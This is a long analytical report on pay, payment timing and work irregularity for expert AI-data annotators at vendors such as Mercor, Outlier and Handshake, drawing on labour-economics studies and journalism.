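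The number of people who accepted the offer is also unknown. One contractor who moved to Nova told Business Insider that the tasks were the same "but for $5 less an hour". The contractor said others had wanted to boycott the project too, but were "not in a financial place to do so". Other generalist work was disappearing at the time. Scale AI had cut a generalist team the month before, and in September Elon Musk's xAI had dropped more than 500 annotators in a shift towards specialists.

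Anyone who measured retention from Musen to Nova would have counted this contractor as a success. Several others called $16 particularly low because some Mercor contractors had earned as much as $60 on earlier projects. They could not refuse it, which reflects their savings and the job market more than whether they thought the pay was fair.

### Employer power in online labour markets

Economists call an employer's power to hold down pay monopsony power, and they measure it by how many workers the employer would lose by paying less. If a 1% cut would drive almost everyone to a competitor, the employer has to pay the market rate, but if hardly anyone would leave, it can pay much less than the work is worth to it.

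In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) first examined how pay affected the time it took workers to take all the tasks in a batch, using about 645,000 batches on Mechanical Turk. Because better-paid batches may also be harder or more urgent, the researchers used machine learning to predict each batch's reward and waiting time from its description and other features. They then tested whether batches that paid more than predicted were also taken sooner than predicted. A 10% higher reward shortened the wait by only about 0.8%.

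They then reanalysed five experiments that had set pay at random. In three of them, the experimenters showed the same task at different rates to different groups of workers who had said they wanted to hear about future tasks. One experiment offered 1,800 people three, four or five cents to judge whether an Amazon review was positive. Of the 600 people offered three cents, 357 accepted. Of the 600 offered five cents, 371 did, so paying two thirds more attracted 14 more people.

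The other two experiments came closer to measuring retention, because they offered people who had finished one task a random amount of extra pay to do more. In one, where participants transcribed Tagalog translations of Adam Smith, a 1% higher offer raised the share who continued by about 0.23%. In the other, which had over 5,000 participants, the increase was 0.05%, too small to distinguish from zero. The weighted average across all five experiments was 0.14%.

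This figure, the labour supply elasticity ε, implies a profitable rate of pay. Suppose an hour of work is worth p to the buyer, who pays w for it. Raising pay by 1% costs the buyer 1% of w on every hour it already gets, and brings in ε% more hours, each worth p − w in profit. The two effects balance when w = ε(p − w), which gives:

w = p × ε / (1 + ε)

With a labor supply elasticity of 0.14, the most profitable rate for a buyer is about 12% of what the work is worth. Dube and colleagues use a version of this calculation that treats attracting workers and keeping them separately, and conclude that Mechanical Turk workers get less than 20% of what their work is worth. That conclusion assumes buyers make full use of their power to set pay, which many may not.

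This is surprising for a site where workers can open any of thousands of tasks with a click. The researchers attribute it to people liking different tasks and finding it hard to tell which are worth doing. For example, workers could not sort tasks by actual hourly pay, because that depends on how long a task takes and whether the buyer approves the work. They also could not bargain with buyers.

Expert annotators face some of the same obstacles. They can't see a project's effective hourly pay in advance, and they work unpaid hours each time they join a new vendor. When the vendor posts a rate, they also have less room to set their own pay than some other freelancers do. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) studied 170,000 openings on a site where freelancers name their own price for each job, and a later survey found that freelancers adjust their price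 to the opening. A vendor that posts one rate for everybody has to raise pay for the whole project to attract a single reluctant expert, which gives it a reason to keep the rate low.

The 0.14 figure shouldn't be applied to experts, though. An expert choosing between two projects may have thousands of dollars at stake, and so has good reason to compare offers, unlike someone deciding whether to do another five-cent task.

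### How strongly leaving responds to pay

The pay elasticity of leaving is the percentage change in the leaving rate when pay rises by 1%. If a 10% raise cuts the monthly leaving rate from 10% to 8%, the elasticity is −2. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for expert annotators.

A standard model of quitting, which Dube, Giuliano and Leonard (2018), in *Fairness and Frictions*, take as their starting point, helps show why experts might differ from one another. In this model, the leaving rate is:

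S(w) = δ + λ[1 − F(w)]

Here δ is the share of people who would leave each month whatever the pay, λ is the number of outside offers a person gets per month, and F(w) is the share of those offers that pay no more than the current rate.

Suppose that δ is 5% and that a fifth of outside offers are better than the current rate. After a 10% raise, only a tenth are better. For an engineer who gets an offer every two months, the monthly chance of leaving falls from 15% to 10%. For a laid-off writer who gets an offer every 20 months, it falls from 6% to 5.5%. The elasticity of leaving with respect to pay is about −3.3 for the engineer and −0.8 for the writer, although both got the same raise and have the same view of what good pay is.

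Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that ranges from full-time employees with a side job to professionals going through layoffs. A change in pay matters most to people who have another option for the same hours that is nearly as good, so those with good jobs elsewhere don't always respond more. A doctor who annotates for Mercor in the evening is choosing between that work and a free evening or another vendor's project, not between Mercor and her hospital salary. If $180 an hour is worth far more to her than either alternative, neither a raise to $200 nor a cut to $160 will change her mind.

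The best recent evidence on how higher pay affects departures comes from warehouses. *The Payoffs of Higher Pay* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) studied a large US company that introduced a minimum base rate of $15 an hour. About half of its warehouses already paid that much, and the others had to raise pay by $0.50 to $2. The study compared changes across warehouses and found that a raise of $1, or 5.5%, cut monthly departures from 8.4 workers per hundred to 4.3. That is an elasticity of −8.7, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to −15.7, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

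The raise came during the pandemic, but the researchers found similar effects at a warehouse that had raised pay by $2 a few years earlier. They suggest that workers responded so strongly because warehouses cluster around transport hubs, with many competing employers nearby. They make the common assumption that pay affects hiring as much as leaving, so they double 8.7 to get a labour supply elasticity of 17.4. With that elasticity, the formula above gives a pay rate of about 95% of what the work is worth, compared with 12% on Mechanical Turk.

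Even such a strong response might not make a general raise worthwhile for a vendor. The hypothetical vendor in the previous section loses 20 of its 200 experts each month and spends $1,350 to replace each one. If the experts earn $60 an hour and work 40 hours a month, a 5% raise costs the vendor $24,000 a month. If all 20 leave by choice, an assumption that favors the raise, the warehouse elasticity implies about nine fewer departures a month, which would save about $11,700 in replacement costs. The savings would cover the raise only if the experts worked less than about 20 hours a month each.

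The warehouse company recovered its costs because its workers also became more productive. They moved 5.7% more boxes per hour for each extra dollar, and missed fewer shifts. An annotation vendor might not see the same gain. On Mechanical Turk, experimenters have found that people do more tasks for higher pay but do them no better, apparently because they come to think their work is worth more. Paying by quota got better work for less money than an equivalent payment per task. An expert whose weekly hours are capped can't work many more hours, so the vendor would need her to work better or faster to recover the cost of higher pay.

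### Unequal raises

People also compare their pay with their colleagues' pay. Dube, Giuliano and Leonard studied a US retailer with more than 700 stores that raised wages in 1996 and 1997, when the federal minimum wage went up. The company grouped employees into pay bands 15 cents wide and moved everyone in a band to the same new wage. An employee just above a boundary could then earn ten cents an hour more than a colleague who had previously earned one cent less. Because the boundaries had nothing to do with performance, the researchers could treat the difference as close to random.

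An extra ten cents, about 2% of pay, reduced the share of employees who left within three months by about five percentage points, compared with an average of 23%. Most of this seems to have come from comparison with colleagues. If the average wage of an employee's peers rose by 1%, her probability of leaving rose by about 20% over three months, 9% over six months and 3% over nine. A ten-cent raise for her peers shortened the typical employee's stay by about a month. The effect of peers' pay came from people who earned less than their peers. Similar raises for everyone had no clear detectable effect on leaving.

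That last result seems to conflict with the one from the warehouses, where everyone at a site got the same raise and departures halved. The size of the raise and the type of worker may each explain some of the difference. The shop employees in the study had an average age of 23, and almost all worked part-time. If few of them were looking at other employers' pay, a small general raise wouldn't have affected their decision to stay, but they could easily see when a colleague got a better raise.

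Vendors can create the same resentment without meaning to. Suppose a vendor is short of tax lawyers and advertises the second half of a project at $110 an hour, while the lawyers who have been on it for a month still get $90. The higher rate attracts recruits, but it gives the experienced lawyers a reason to leave if they find out about it, and their knowledge of the project is the hardest to replace. They are likely to find out if the listing is public or everyone shares a Slack channel. Raising everyone's rate would cost more in pay, but paying only recruits more has the added cost of replacing any lawyers who leave. No one has tested whether lawyers care as much about a $20 gap as shop workers did about ten cents.

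### Cuts and low starting rates

A vendor can start at a low rate or cut to it from a higher one. Suppose 120 experts could do a project, and the lowest hourly rates they would accept are spread evenly from $40 to $100. If the vendor offers $60, 40 experts join and none has a reason to leave over pay. If it offers $80, 80 join, but half leave when it later cuts the rate to $60. Either way, the vendor ends up with the same 40 experts, but it can report 100% retention in the first case and only 50% in the second. In the second case, it also had 40 more experts until the cut, and paid to recruit and train them.

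In practice the cut is likely to do more damage than this, because people get used to what they earn. Chen and Horton (2016), in *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, tested wage cuts on online workers who were paid by the task and had little or no contact with the buyer. These workers quickly came to see their current rate as normal and tended to quit when offered a lower one, rather than treating each task as a separate deal. In a Mechanical Turk experiment, Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler (*Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes*) found that cuts changed how much people worked by more than equal raises did, especially whether they worked at all. An estimate of how many experts a 10% raise would keep is therefore likely to understate how many a 10% cut would lose.

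Chen and Horton found that fewer workers quit when the buyer gave a reason for a pay cut that seemed fair, while a reason that seemed unfair may have led to worse work afterwards. No workers quit when the buyer didn't explicitly ask whether they wanted to continue, and the quality of their work did not appear to suffer. When Mercor closed Musen and invited people to Nova, it was asking all of them whether they wanted to continue. Its explanation about steadier hours could have seemed fair to someone who had experienced Musen's interruptions, but it was less likely to persuade the contractor who found the tasks identical.

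A pay cut can also change who stays. Emanuel and Harrington cite a study of a sales firm where one division cut commissions and more people then left, especially the more productive ones. The same could well happen with expert annotators, since the knowledge that makes their rubrics valuable often makes other employers want them too. At the low end of the market, Yang reports that data companies have responded to high turnover by recruiting people with fewer alternatives, including disabled people through local government schemes. Many of these recruits have nowhere else to go if they leave, so hiring them can improve retention without raising pay.

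## When and how reliably experts are paid

Most of the larger vendors pay weekly or twice a month. On hourly projects, experts can usually expect to be paid for the time they record honestly, even if a reviewer dislikes the result. Many other projects pay per task, and a rejection can leave experts unpaid for several hours' work.

### From a finished task to money in the bank

At Mercor, experts on hourly projects record their time in Insightful, a monitoring program. The pay week ends at midnight on Friday in India, which is 11:30 on Friday morning in California during the summer. Staff then check the records, and Mercor releases the money the following Wednesday. If an expert in California works from 10:30 to 12:30 that Friday, Mercor releases her pay for the first hour after five days and for the second hour after twelve.

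Mercor pays experts through the payment company Stripe, or through Wise where Stripe is unavailable. One Mercor help page lists a maximum of five business days for a standard Stripe transfer to reach a bank, while another lists seven. Mercor offers some experts an instant transfer, which takes about half an hour, for a 1% fee. Experts who use Wise have to claim each payment through a link that expires. Mercor warns that if a bank returns a Stripe payment, the next attempt takes 10 to 15 business days.

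New experts wait longest because Stripe holds everyone's first payout for seven days. Suppose an engineer starts on a Monday at $80 an hour and works 20 hours a week. Mercor releases her first week's pay on Wednesday of the second week, and Stripe holds it until Wednesday of the third. By then she has worked two full weeks, worth $3,200, unpaid. If the transfer takes another five business days, her first pay arrives in her fourth week.

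Experts may also be paid for fewer hours than they record. In Mercor's example, someone records six hours, a reviewer finds that the timer ran for four of them without any project work, and Mercor pays for two. Mercor promises that a person makes every such decision and that it won't deduct honestly recorded hours because the work was poor. But it also tells experts not to expect to stay on a project after a deduction. Experts have to object before the next pay week ends, and Mercor's decision is final. The deadline falls two days after the Wednesday payout, so anyone who waits for the money to reach their bank before checking the amount may be too late. Handshake, by contrast, asks people to wait for the deposit before they dispute it.

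On projects that pay per task, an expert's pay depends on review. Mindrift, an AI training platform, pays nothing for a task that fails its quality check or expires before submission, although some projects allow a second attempt. Some projects on Alignerr, another such platform, pay for every task that completes review, while others pay only for tasks that reviewers also accept.

On some hourly tasks, Handshake caps the paid time and pays only if the expert submits the task successfully. An expert who spends five hours on a task that pays $100 an hour for up to three hours earns $300, or $60 an hour. If her computer fails, she isn't paid for the lost time.

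Careful experts often disagree, as they did in GDPval, so a reviewer may reject work that was done carefully. A lawyer whose reviewer disagrees with her could lose future projects at Mercor, and at Mindrift she could also lose the pay for the work she has just done.

Prolific lets the client decide whether to pay for submitted work. Prolific's *When will I be paid for a study?* says that work is approved automatically if the client has not reviewed it within 22 days. Prolific also sets aside the client's money while work awaits review, which should protect participants if the client runs out of funds. But it's hard to tell how often people go unpaid. According to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, participants with too many rejections lose their accounts, and clients may instead ask someone to withdraw a submission and give up the pay. Many would agree in order to avoid a rejection, so a count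 of rejections would miss some unpaid work.

### Vendors' schedules

Weekly payment is common, and Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* describes one such schedule. In its *Expert support program*, micro1 promises to pay on fixed dates twice a month, while CrowdGen's *Choose how you get paid* describes a monthly schedule for online annotation work. According to DataAnnotation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, annotators record their own hours, wait a few days for the company to approve them, and then choose when to request their money.

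| Vendor | When it sends the money | Days from work to sending |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Tuesday, for the previous Tuesday to Monday | 1–7 |
| Handshake | Usually by Wednesday, for the previous Monday to Sunday | 3–9 |
| Alignerr | By Friday, for the previous Monday to Sunday | 5–11 |
| Mercor | Wednesday, for the week that ended on Friday | 5–12 |
| Mindrift | The 5th and 20th of each month | 5–20 |
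| micro1 | Twice a month | Up to about 15, plus processing |
| CrowdGen | By the 14th, for the previous month | 14–44 |
| DataAnnotation | Within a few days of a request | Depends on approval and the request |
| Prolific | When the client approves the work | Up to 22 |

The ranges assume prompt approval and exclude the time the final transfer takes. A slow review can delay payment by much longer than the extra review time. For example, if Mindrift approves a task on the 15th, it pays the expert on the 20th. If it approves the task on the 17th, it pays on the 5th of the next month, about two weeks later.

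### Speed, predictability and certainty

An expert may care about how soon the money comes, whether she knows the date in advance, and whether it comes at all. A simple formula puts the first and last of these on the same scale:

value today = q × w / (1 + r)^(d/365)

Here w is the pay for a piece of work, d is the number of days until the pay arrives, q is the probability that it arrives, and r is what the expert pays to borrow money for a year.

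A one-in-twenty risk of never being paid costs an expert more than a 30-day delay. For an expert who is owed $1,000 and borrows at 30% a year, typical of expensive credit, a certain payment in 30 days is worth about $979 today, a loss of about 2%. An immediate payment with a one-in-twenty chance of never arriving is worth $950 on average, a loss of 5%. A delay would have to last 71 days to cost this expert as much, and more than a year to cost as much for an expert with savings that earn 5% a year.

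Moving from CrowdGen's schedule to Handshake's would cut the average wait for payment from about 29 days to six. For an expert who borrows at 30%, the shorter wait is worth about 1.6% of pay. Reducing the share of work that goes unpaid from 5% to 3% would be worth slightly more, and would help experts with no debts just as much.

By the same formula, paying Mercor's 1% instant-transfer fee to get money a week sooner is like borrowing at 69% a year. The rate is higher if the standard transfer would have taken less than a week. Mercor recommends instant transfers only to people who need the money that day, and says most contractors use the free transfer. This suggests that a few days make little difference to most of them, though instant transfers aren't available in every country.

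The formula does not capture the cost of unpredictable payment. Suppose one vendor always pays after 15 days, and another is equally likely to pay after 5 days or 25. At a 30% borrowing cost, the formula values the unpredictable schedule about three cents higher on $1,000, because the gain from early payment slightly outweighs the loss from late payment. But if the expert's rent is due on day 20 and her landlord charges a $50 late fee, the unpredictable schedule costs her $25 on average, which is more than the cost of a 30-day delay she knew about in advance.

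Average losses from rejection also don't show how much an expert's income can vary when tasks are large. An expert who does five tasks worth $400 each, with a 5% chance of rejection on each, loses $100 on average. She will probably lose nothing, but there is a 23% chance she loses at least $400. A generalist with hundreds of small tasks and the same rejection rate would have a much steadier income.

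### Experiments on earlier and later pay

The best evidence on how pay timing affects work comes from people far poorer than most expert annotators. For *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (2024), Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues hired 408 men in rural Odisha, India, to make disposable plates from leaves for two weeks, and paid them by the piece. The jobs took place in the agricultural off-season, when work was scarce. About 86% of the men were worried about money, and 71% had debts.

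One group received all its pay on the last day. The other received what it had earned so far four days before the end, and the rest on the last day. Both groups earned the same piece rate, so only the timing of pay differed. In the three days after the early payment, the men who received it were 40 percentage points more likely to repay a loan. From the day after the payment, they also produced 6.9% more plates than the others. The gains were concentrated among the poorer workers. The men paid early also seemed to make fewer careless mistakes, although the evidence for that was weaker across the whole group.

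Telling the men their payment dates in advance had no detectable effect. Their output rose only once they had the money, which fits the researchers' explanation that debts and household needs had been distracting them. If this carries over to annotation, a vendor can't get the same benefit just by publishing its payment schedule. The study can't show an effect on retention, because the job lasted two weeks and attendance was already 98.3%. The effect on output may also depend on how much hardship workers face. Kaur and colleagues cite an American study that compared low-income people before and after their regular payday and found no difference in their thinking or decisions.

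Brune, Chyn and Kerwin (2021), in *Pay Me Later*, offered workers on a tea estate in Malawi the chance to defer part of their wages for three months. The deferred wages earned no interest and prices were rising by about 15% a year, yet 870 of the 1,897 workers who heard about the scheme (46%) agreed to join. The researchers gave places to half of those who agreed, chosen at random. These workers deferred 14% of their wages on average, and fewer than 3% left the scheme early.

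The scheme increased the workers' total reported savings by 23%, so they were not just shifting money from their other savings. Two years later, after two more rounds of the scheme, they were 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a metal roof. They also became more productive. In a follow-up experiment, workers who had to hand over the cash themselves saved half as much as those whose employer deducted it automatically.

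IPA's *Dairy Market Responses to Saving Constraints in Kenya* reports on a study of 398 Kenyan dairy farmers, who chose monthly payment at a lower milk price over daily payment at a higher one. Casaburi and Macchiavello (2019), in *Demand and Supply of Infrequent Payments as a Commitment Device*, conclude that the farmers used monthly payment to make themselves save for large purchases. Farmers paid monthly have to trust the buyer to pay, and the paper also found that weak enforcement of contracts limited competition among buyers to offer monthly payment.

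These results conflict less than they seem to. Early pay let the Indian workers repay debts during a season with little work. The Malawian workers joined during the main harvest, when they earned most, and still received about 86% of their wages on the normal fortnightly payday. The deferred part served as a savings account. The estate had a bank branch with free accounts, but few people used it, apparently because of its opening hours and queues. The same person might want enough money now to pay this week's rent and some help saving the rest.

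The Malawian and Kenyan results are weak arguments for making annotators wait for their pay, because the workers and farmers chose to defer their money, while an annotator on a monthly schedule has no choice. An engineer in a rich country can also save through an automatic transfer to a savings account, which leaves her in control of her money.

### Late and missing payments at annotation vendors

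AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. One Outlier worker in India had earned about $5 but had still not been paid a week later. The worker continued until the balance reached roughly $20 to $30. Outlier then emailed the worker about a policy breach, suspended the account and paid nothing.

An American teacher with a PhD spent two hours on a document for Outlier. The system flagged two problems, and the teacher fixed one but ran out of time before finding the other, so Outlier paid nothing for the task. Not every Outlier project worked this way, and interviews can't show how common such losses are. The company responded to AlgorithmWatch's accusations of wage theft but not to its specific questions.

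In a separate account of improvements to its payment system, Outlier says it resolved 96% of pay queries within ten days over a twelve-week period. It doesn't say how many queries it received, and it might count a query as resolved if it refused to pay. The other 4% of queries were still unresolved after ten days, not counting any delay before people complained.

Mercor's payment records were disorderly in 2025. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* quotes a former employee saying the company had no payroll system for daily payments to contractors on some projects. Another employee, who ran one of those projects, often paid contractors through the payment app Venmo and recorded the money as "special bonuses". A Mercor spokesperson said the founders did not know about this, while the former employee called it an open secret. Mercor had more formal systems by late December. The contractors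 may well have been paid quickly, but anyone who later disputed an amount could have had trouble proving what the payment was for.

Handshake also had trouble paying on schedule during its first year of AI work. Stripe, which supplied the replacement payment system, attributes this to the original one. Handshake switched in December 2025 and now pays every Wednesday. Stripe says 95% of applicants now complete the payment set-up, up from 40% or 60% (its account gives both figures). Stripe has an interest in making the old system look bad, and these figures cover people joining, so they don't show whether regular payment makes experts stay.

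### What carries over to well-paid experts

None of the experiments above tested expert annotators. The Indian result probably has little relevance to a doctor with a hospital salary, because being paid a week earlier is unlikely to settle a debt or relieve much worry for her. It may apply to experts who depend on annotation for rent, such as the laid-off writers and screenwriters who now do this work. A vendor that wants to know whether faster payment improves retention should look at these groups separately.

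Late payment might keep some people on a project for a while. The Outlier worker in India continued after the first missed payment. An expert with three tasks still under review also has a reason to stay, because she may have to revise them to be paid for them. She would count as retained, although she might leave as soon as the money arrives.

Certainty of payment should matter to salaried experts too, and one missed payment can change their view of a vendor more than many punctual ones. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new vendor pays 99% of the time and a 10% chance that it pays half the time. She expects to receive her pay 94% of the time. Her estimate rises to 96% if the first payment arrives but falls to 57% if it doesn't, which lowers her expected pay for an $80 hour to about $46.

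The engineer can easily find a better use for her evening at that price. The first payment is therefore the riskiest for a vendor to miss, and at Mercor it also takes the longest to arrive. Telling new experts about Stripe's seven-day hold before they start would at least keep them from mistaking a routine delay for a missed payment.

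## Steady work and variety of projects

An expert annotator with a good hourly rate and a vendor that pays on time can still earn little because the work keeps stopping. Katya, the former journalist and content marketer, had been on her first Mercor project for two days when it abruptly paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. According to *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature in the Verge and New York Magazine, she had been enjoying herself, thought the pay was very good, and felt it was "like having a real job".

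On Katya's second project, rating chatbot conversations, there was less work. Managers announced on Slack that tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone raced to finish as many as possible before they ran out. Katya started leaving the dinner table when her phone sounded. Her third project was almost the same as her first but paid $8 an hour less. She also had to find questions that the AI model would get wrong, with no extra time. She has applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

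After one project had been paused for weeks, Katya applied for work at a coffee shop, where she would at least know her weekly hours. Then she got a phone alert that one of her projects had restarted.

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, and nearly all said that projects became more demanding and paid less as they went on, though people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Some projects do last, and one interviewee with a master's degree in linguistics had a year of steady rubric work.

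### Why projects start, pause and stop

People across the industry described the same cycle to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until they have produced a first batch. They then wait while the developer finds out how the batch affects its model. The developer may order more of the same, ask for something slightly different, try another vendor or stop. If it wants only organic chemists, the others lose their places, however good their work was.

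A changed order can also lead to a pay cut. Suppose a vendor charges a client $600 for a task and expects an expert to finish it in five hours at $80 an hour, leaving $200 for the vendor's costs and profit. If new instructions make the task take seven hours, the expert earns $560. The vendor can ask the client for more money, cut the rate to about $57, or tell experts to finish in five hours anyway. One retail expert told Dzieza that the target time for her tasks fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the time-tracking software and got help from chatbots, which vendors forbid. The client was paying for human expertise and may have received less of it because of the shorter target.

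Many orders are meant to be short from the start. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the vendor Invisible Technologies, describes most of its work as "hyper-specific experts for short sprints at a time". A client might want 50 experts in computational biology overnight and usable data within a week. Fitzpatrick adds that AI companies often order data from several vendors and compare the results. An expert whose vendor loses the comparison may lose her project through no fault of her own.

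The market depends on very few buyers. *Feeding the machine*, a Verge feature from late 2025, puts spending on training data at more than $10 billion that year, most of it from about five companies, based on rough industry estimates. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025, rival developers moved their orders elsewhere, and demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight. Total demand for experts may have changed little that week, but experts who worked only for Scale could have lost work while Handshake was short of people.

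A project can also end because it has succeeded. The linguist used to submit three or four rubrics a week, each based on a question the model could not answer. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, so he was lucky to complete one rubric a week. The others had the same trouble, and the project soon closed. When he looked for another, he found requests only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. He had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza.

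Entry requirements are also rising. A Mercor product manager told Fast Company Middle East that software engineers now need experience in an unusual programming language or very strong scores in coding contests. An engineer who did well on last year's project might not qualify for the next one.

### Why vendors recruit more people than they need

Developers cause much of the irregularity, but vendors decide how to share out the work. Suppose a client orders 600 hours of tasks. A vendor can split them among 30 experts, who each get 20 hours and finish in three to four days if they work six hours a day. With 100 experts, the vendor can finish in one day, but each expert gets only six hours and, at $60 an hour, earns $360 instead of $1,200.

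Vendors have a reason to prefer a larger pool of experts, because the client gets its data sooner and the vendor pays the same for experts' time. Independent contractors cost the vendor nothing while they wait. A surplus also makes people start quickly, since the tasks may be gone in an hour. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that every vendor arranges things so that "they don't really make promises to people". The employee said that clients don't keep vendors informed either, and that a vendor may train a thousand people before an order falls through.

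Losing an expert between batches is expensive for a vendor. Mercor's contractors sign up with Handshake, micro1, Alignerr and other vendors while they wait. If each idle expert had a 10% chance per week of leaving for other work, the vendor would lose about 41% of the group in five weeks (1 − 0.9⁵). A screenwriter whom Dzieza calls Mimi was told for five weeks that a project was about to start. She was still available when it did, but she was a single mother who needed the money.

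Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job. Experts who know this before they start can partly plan for it, but they can't plan around a project whose start keeps being delayed.

### What predictable hours are worth

The best evidence on how much people dislike irregular hours comes from job applicants. Comparing pay across existing jobs doesn't work well, because jobs with changing schedules tend to be worse in other ways too. Americans whose schedules vary from week to week earn about 8% less than similar workers, although one would expect them to earn more to make up for the inconvenience.

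Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, avoided this problem while recruiting for a national call centre in the United States. They advertised in 68 metropolitan areas and had roughly 7,000 applicants choose between two descriptions of the job. One was always a 40-hour week in an office, from nine to five on weekdays. The other had a randomly chosen difference, such as working from home, choosing one's own hours or having the employer set the schedule at short notice. They also randomly varied the pay gap between the two jobs to see how much money it took to change applicants' choices.

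Mas and Pallais used test questions to estimate that about a quarter of applicants were not paying attention to the job descriptions. If those people chose at random, one in eight of all applicants would pick the worse job even when everybody agreed which job was worse. Mas and Pallais corrected their results for this inattention.

The average applicant would give up 20% of pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice. Almost 40% would refuse such a job even if it paid 25% more than the regular one. On average, applicants would give up 8% of pay to work from home. Most would give up nothing to choose their own hours, although a minority valued this highly. Applicants' choices showed no relationship to their education. A separate, nationally representative survey gave very similar results.

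At $80 an hour, 20% would be $16, but that figure is probably wrong for many expert annotators. Mas and Pallais found that applicants disliked employer-set schedules because they might have to work evenings or weekends. The unpredictability itself mattered much less. When tasks appeared at seven in the evening, Mimi worked as many hours as she could before bed and spent no time with her child. She would gain a lot if the vendor released them at ten in the morning. A doctor who works days at a hospital would prefer the evening. A vendor could ask its experts when they are free before it schedules a release.

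The call centre also offered a full week's work, which few vendors do. When Mas and Pallais asked applicants to choose between 20 and 40 hours a week, the average applicant was willing to accept $6 an hour less to get 40. Someone who lives on annotation might feel the same way, and would gain little from choosing her own hours if only six hours a week were available.

### What self-chosen hours are worth

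Uber drivers seem to value flexible hours far more than the call-centre applicants did. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017) used data on drivers' hours and hourly earnings to estimate their reservation wages, the lowest pay for which they would work at a given time. A driver who gets $25 for an hour she would have worked for $15 has a surplus of $10. The paper estimated that drivers get more than twice the surplus they would get in less flexible arrangements, and that they would cut their hours by more than two thirds if they had to work inflexible hours at the same pay.

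The same reasoning applies to a lawyer who annotates for $90 an hour. She would accept $50 on a quiet Tuesday evening, but no less than $150 on the evening before a trial. If she can choose when to work, she works for an hour on Tuesday, skips the other evening and is $40 better off. If the project requires an hour on both evenings, she gains $40 on Tuesday but loses $60 on the evening before the trial, so she would do better to refuse the project, even though its rate is the same.

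Uber supplied the data to one of the researchers and had the right to review how the paper represented confidential information. Chen and colleagues also studied people who had chosen to drive for Uber, many presumably because they could set their own hours, whereas the call-centre applicants had answered an advert that didn't mention the schedule. This selection effect could explain most of the difference between the two results, especially as some of the call-centre applicants did value flexibility highly.

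Expert annotators probably include both kinds of people. A practising lawyer who does five hours a week resembles the drivers, since she couldn't take the work on a fixed schedule. An unemployed writer who wants 40 hours may have more in common with the call-centre applicants. An offer of "flexible work" would attract the lawyer, but the writer would care more about how many hours the vendor could supply.

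### Free hours and a steady supply of tasks

People can want both flexible hours and steady work, because they can only choose their hours if work is available when they want it. A driver can start at three in the afternoon only if somebody wants a ride then. Similarly, an annotator who may work whenever she likes, but finds tasks only when a manager releases them, can refuse work but has very little choice about when to do it.

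An engineer who wants ten paid hours a week at $80 an hour would have to keep about 33 hours free if her project had tasks only 30% of the time, unpredictably. If she could do nothing else while she waited, her effective pay would be $24 an hour. If she could read or do housework, she would lose less by waiting, though she still couldn't go out.

The vendor could help her without any more work from the client by reserving ten hours of tasks for her on Monday and giving her until Friday to finish them. She would know her income for the week and could work at midnight. The client would have to wait until Friday for data that a crowd racing for tasks might produce on Monday afternoon, but clients who want results within a week may accept that. If she hadn't started by Wednesday, the vendor could pass her tasks to someone else.

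Reserving tasks doesn't help when there are none, so a vendor might pay people to remain available during a pause. In the earlier hypothetical example, replacing an expert cost $1,350. Guaranteeing an expert five paid hours a week at $80 an hour would cost $800 over a two-week pause, which would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of losing her by at least 59 percentage points. A retainer of $100 a week would cost $200 over the same period and would need to cut that chance by only 15 points. A small payment like this could make sense for the few experts who are hardest to replace, but probably not for a large group of generalists.

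An accurate forecast would cost less than either payment. Vendors often lack one because clients haven't told them when work will arrive, but they can at least tell annotators that. Hearing "No tasks before Thursday" would have let Mimi plan several evenings, even if the vendor knew nothing about Friday.

### What variety can do for an expert

Changing projects can relieve experts' boredom and teach them skills that qualify them for other work. A mathematician with 20 guaranteed hours a week might still leave if she spent all of them writing the same kind of geometry problem.

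Working on several projects can also protect an expert's income. If each project has tasks in half of all weeks and they pause independently, an expert will have some work in 50% of weeks with one project, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. But projects for the same client may pause together, in which case a second might add no weeks of work. A vendor that depends on a few clients can't spread this risk very well, which is a reason for experts to join more than one vendor.

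Broad knowledge helps annotators find steady work. One chemist who spoke to Dzieza had also found projects that involved playing poker and singing. The linguist had a narrower specialism and ran out of projects when clients moved to other subjects. But an expert with one rare skill may earn more per hour than someone who can join almost any project.

Some of the best evidence on variety comes from *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012), which studied two and a half years of records from a Japanese bank's home loan application line. Employees were more productive within a single day when they kept to the same task, but over a longer period, those who had worked on different tasks did better, partly because they had practiced switching. A vendor could apply this by keeping an expert on one project for the day and offering her a different one later in the month.

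The bank's employees did short tasks that formed part of the same process, so they could switch between them without learning a new client's rules. Switching is likely to be harder for expert annotators, and the benefits are likely to take longer to appear. A rubric can take ten hours or more, so few experts would want to change projects in the middle of the day.

### Interruptions, breaks and boredom

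Task order and delays can slow generalists down. For *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (2015), Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues varied both while giving small tasks to 338 online workers. Doing unrelated tasks in a row increased completion time by up to 57%. A long delay between two related tasks increased it by up to 102%, presumably because people forgot what they had been doing.

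Those are the largest effects the researchers found, and the tasks were small. Still, a pause in an expert project may have a similar effect. A lawyer who returns after three weeks has to remind herself what the reviewers wanted, and the instructions may have changed. If her target time stays the same, she has to hurry or work unpaid to catch up. Chris, a television writer whom Dzieza interviewed, turned off his timer while he read instructions because he was afraid of losing his place if he looked slow.

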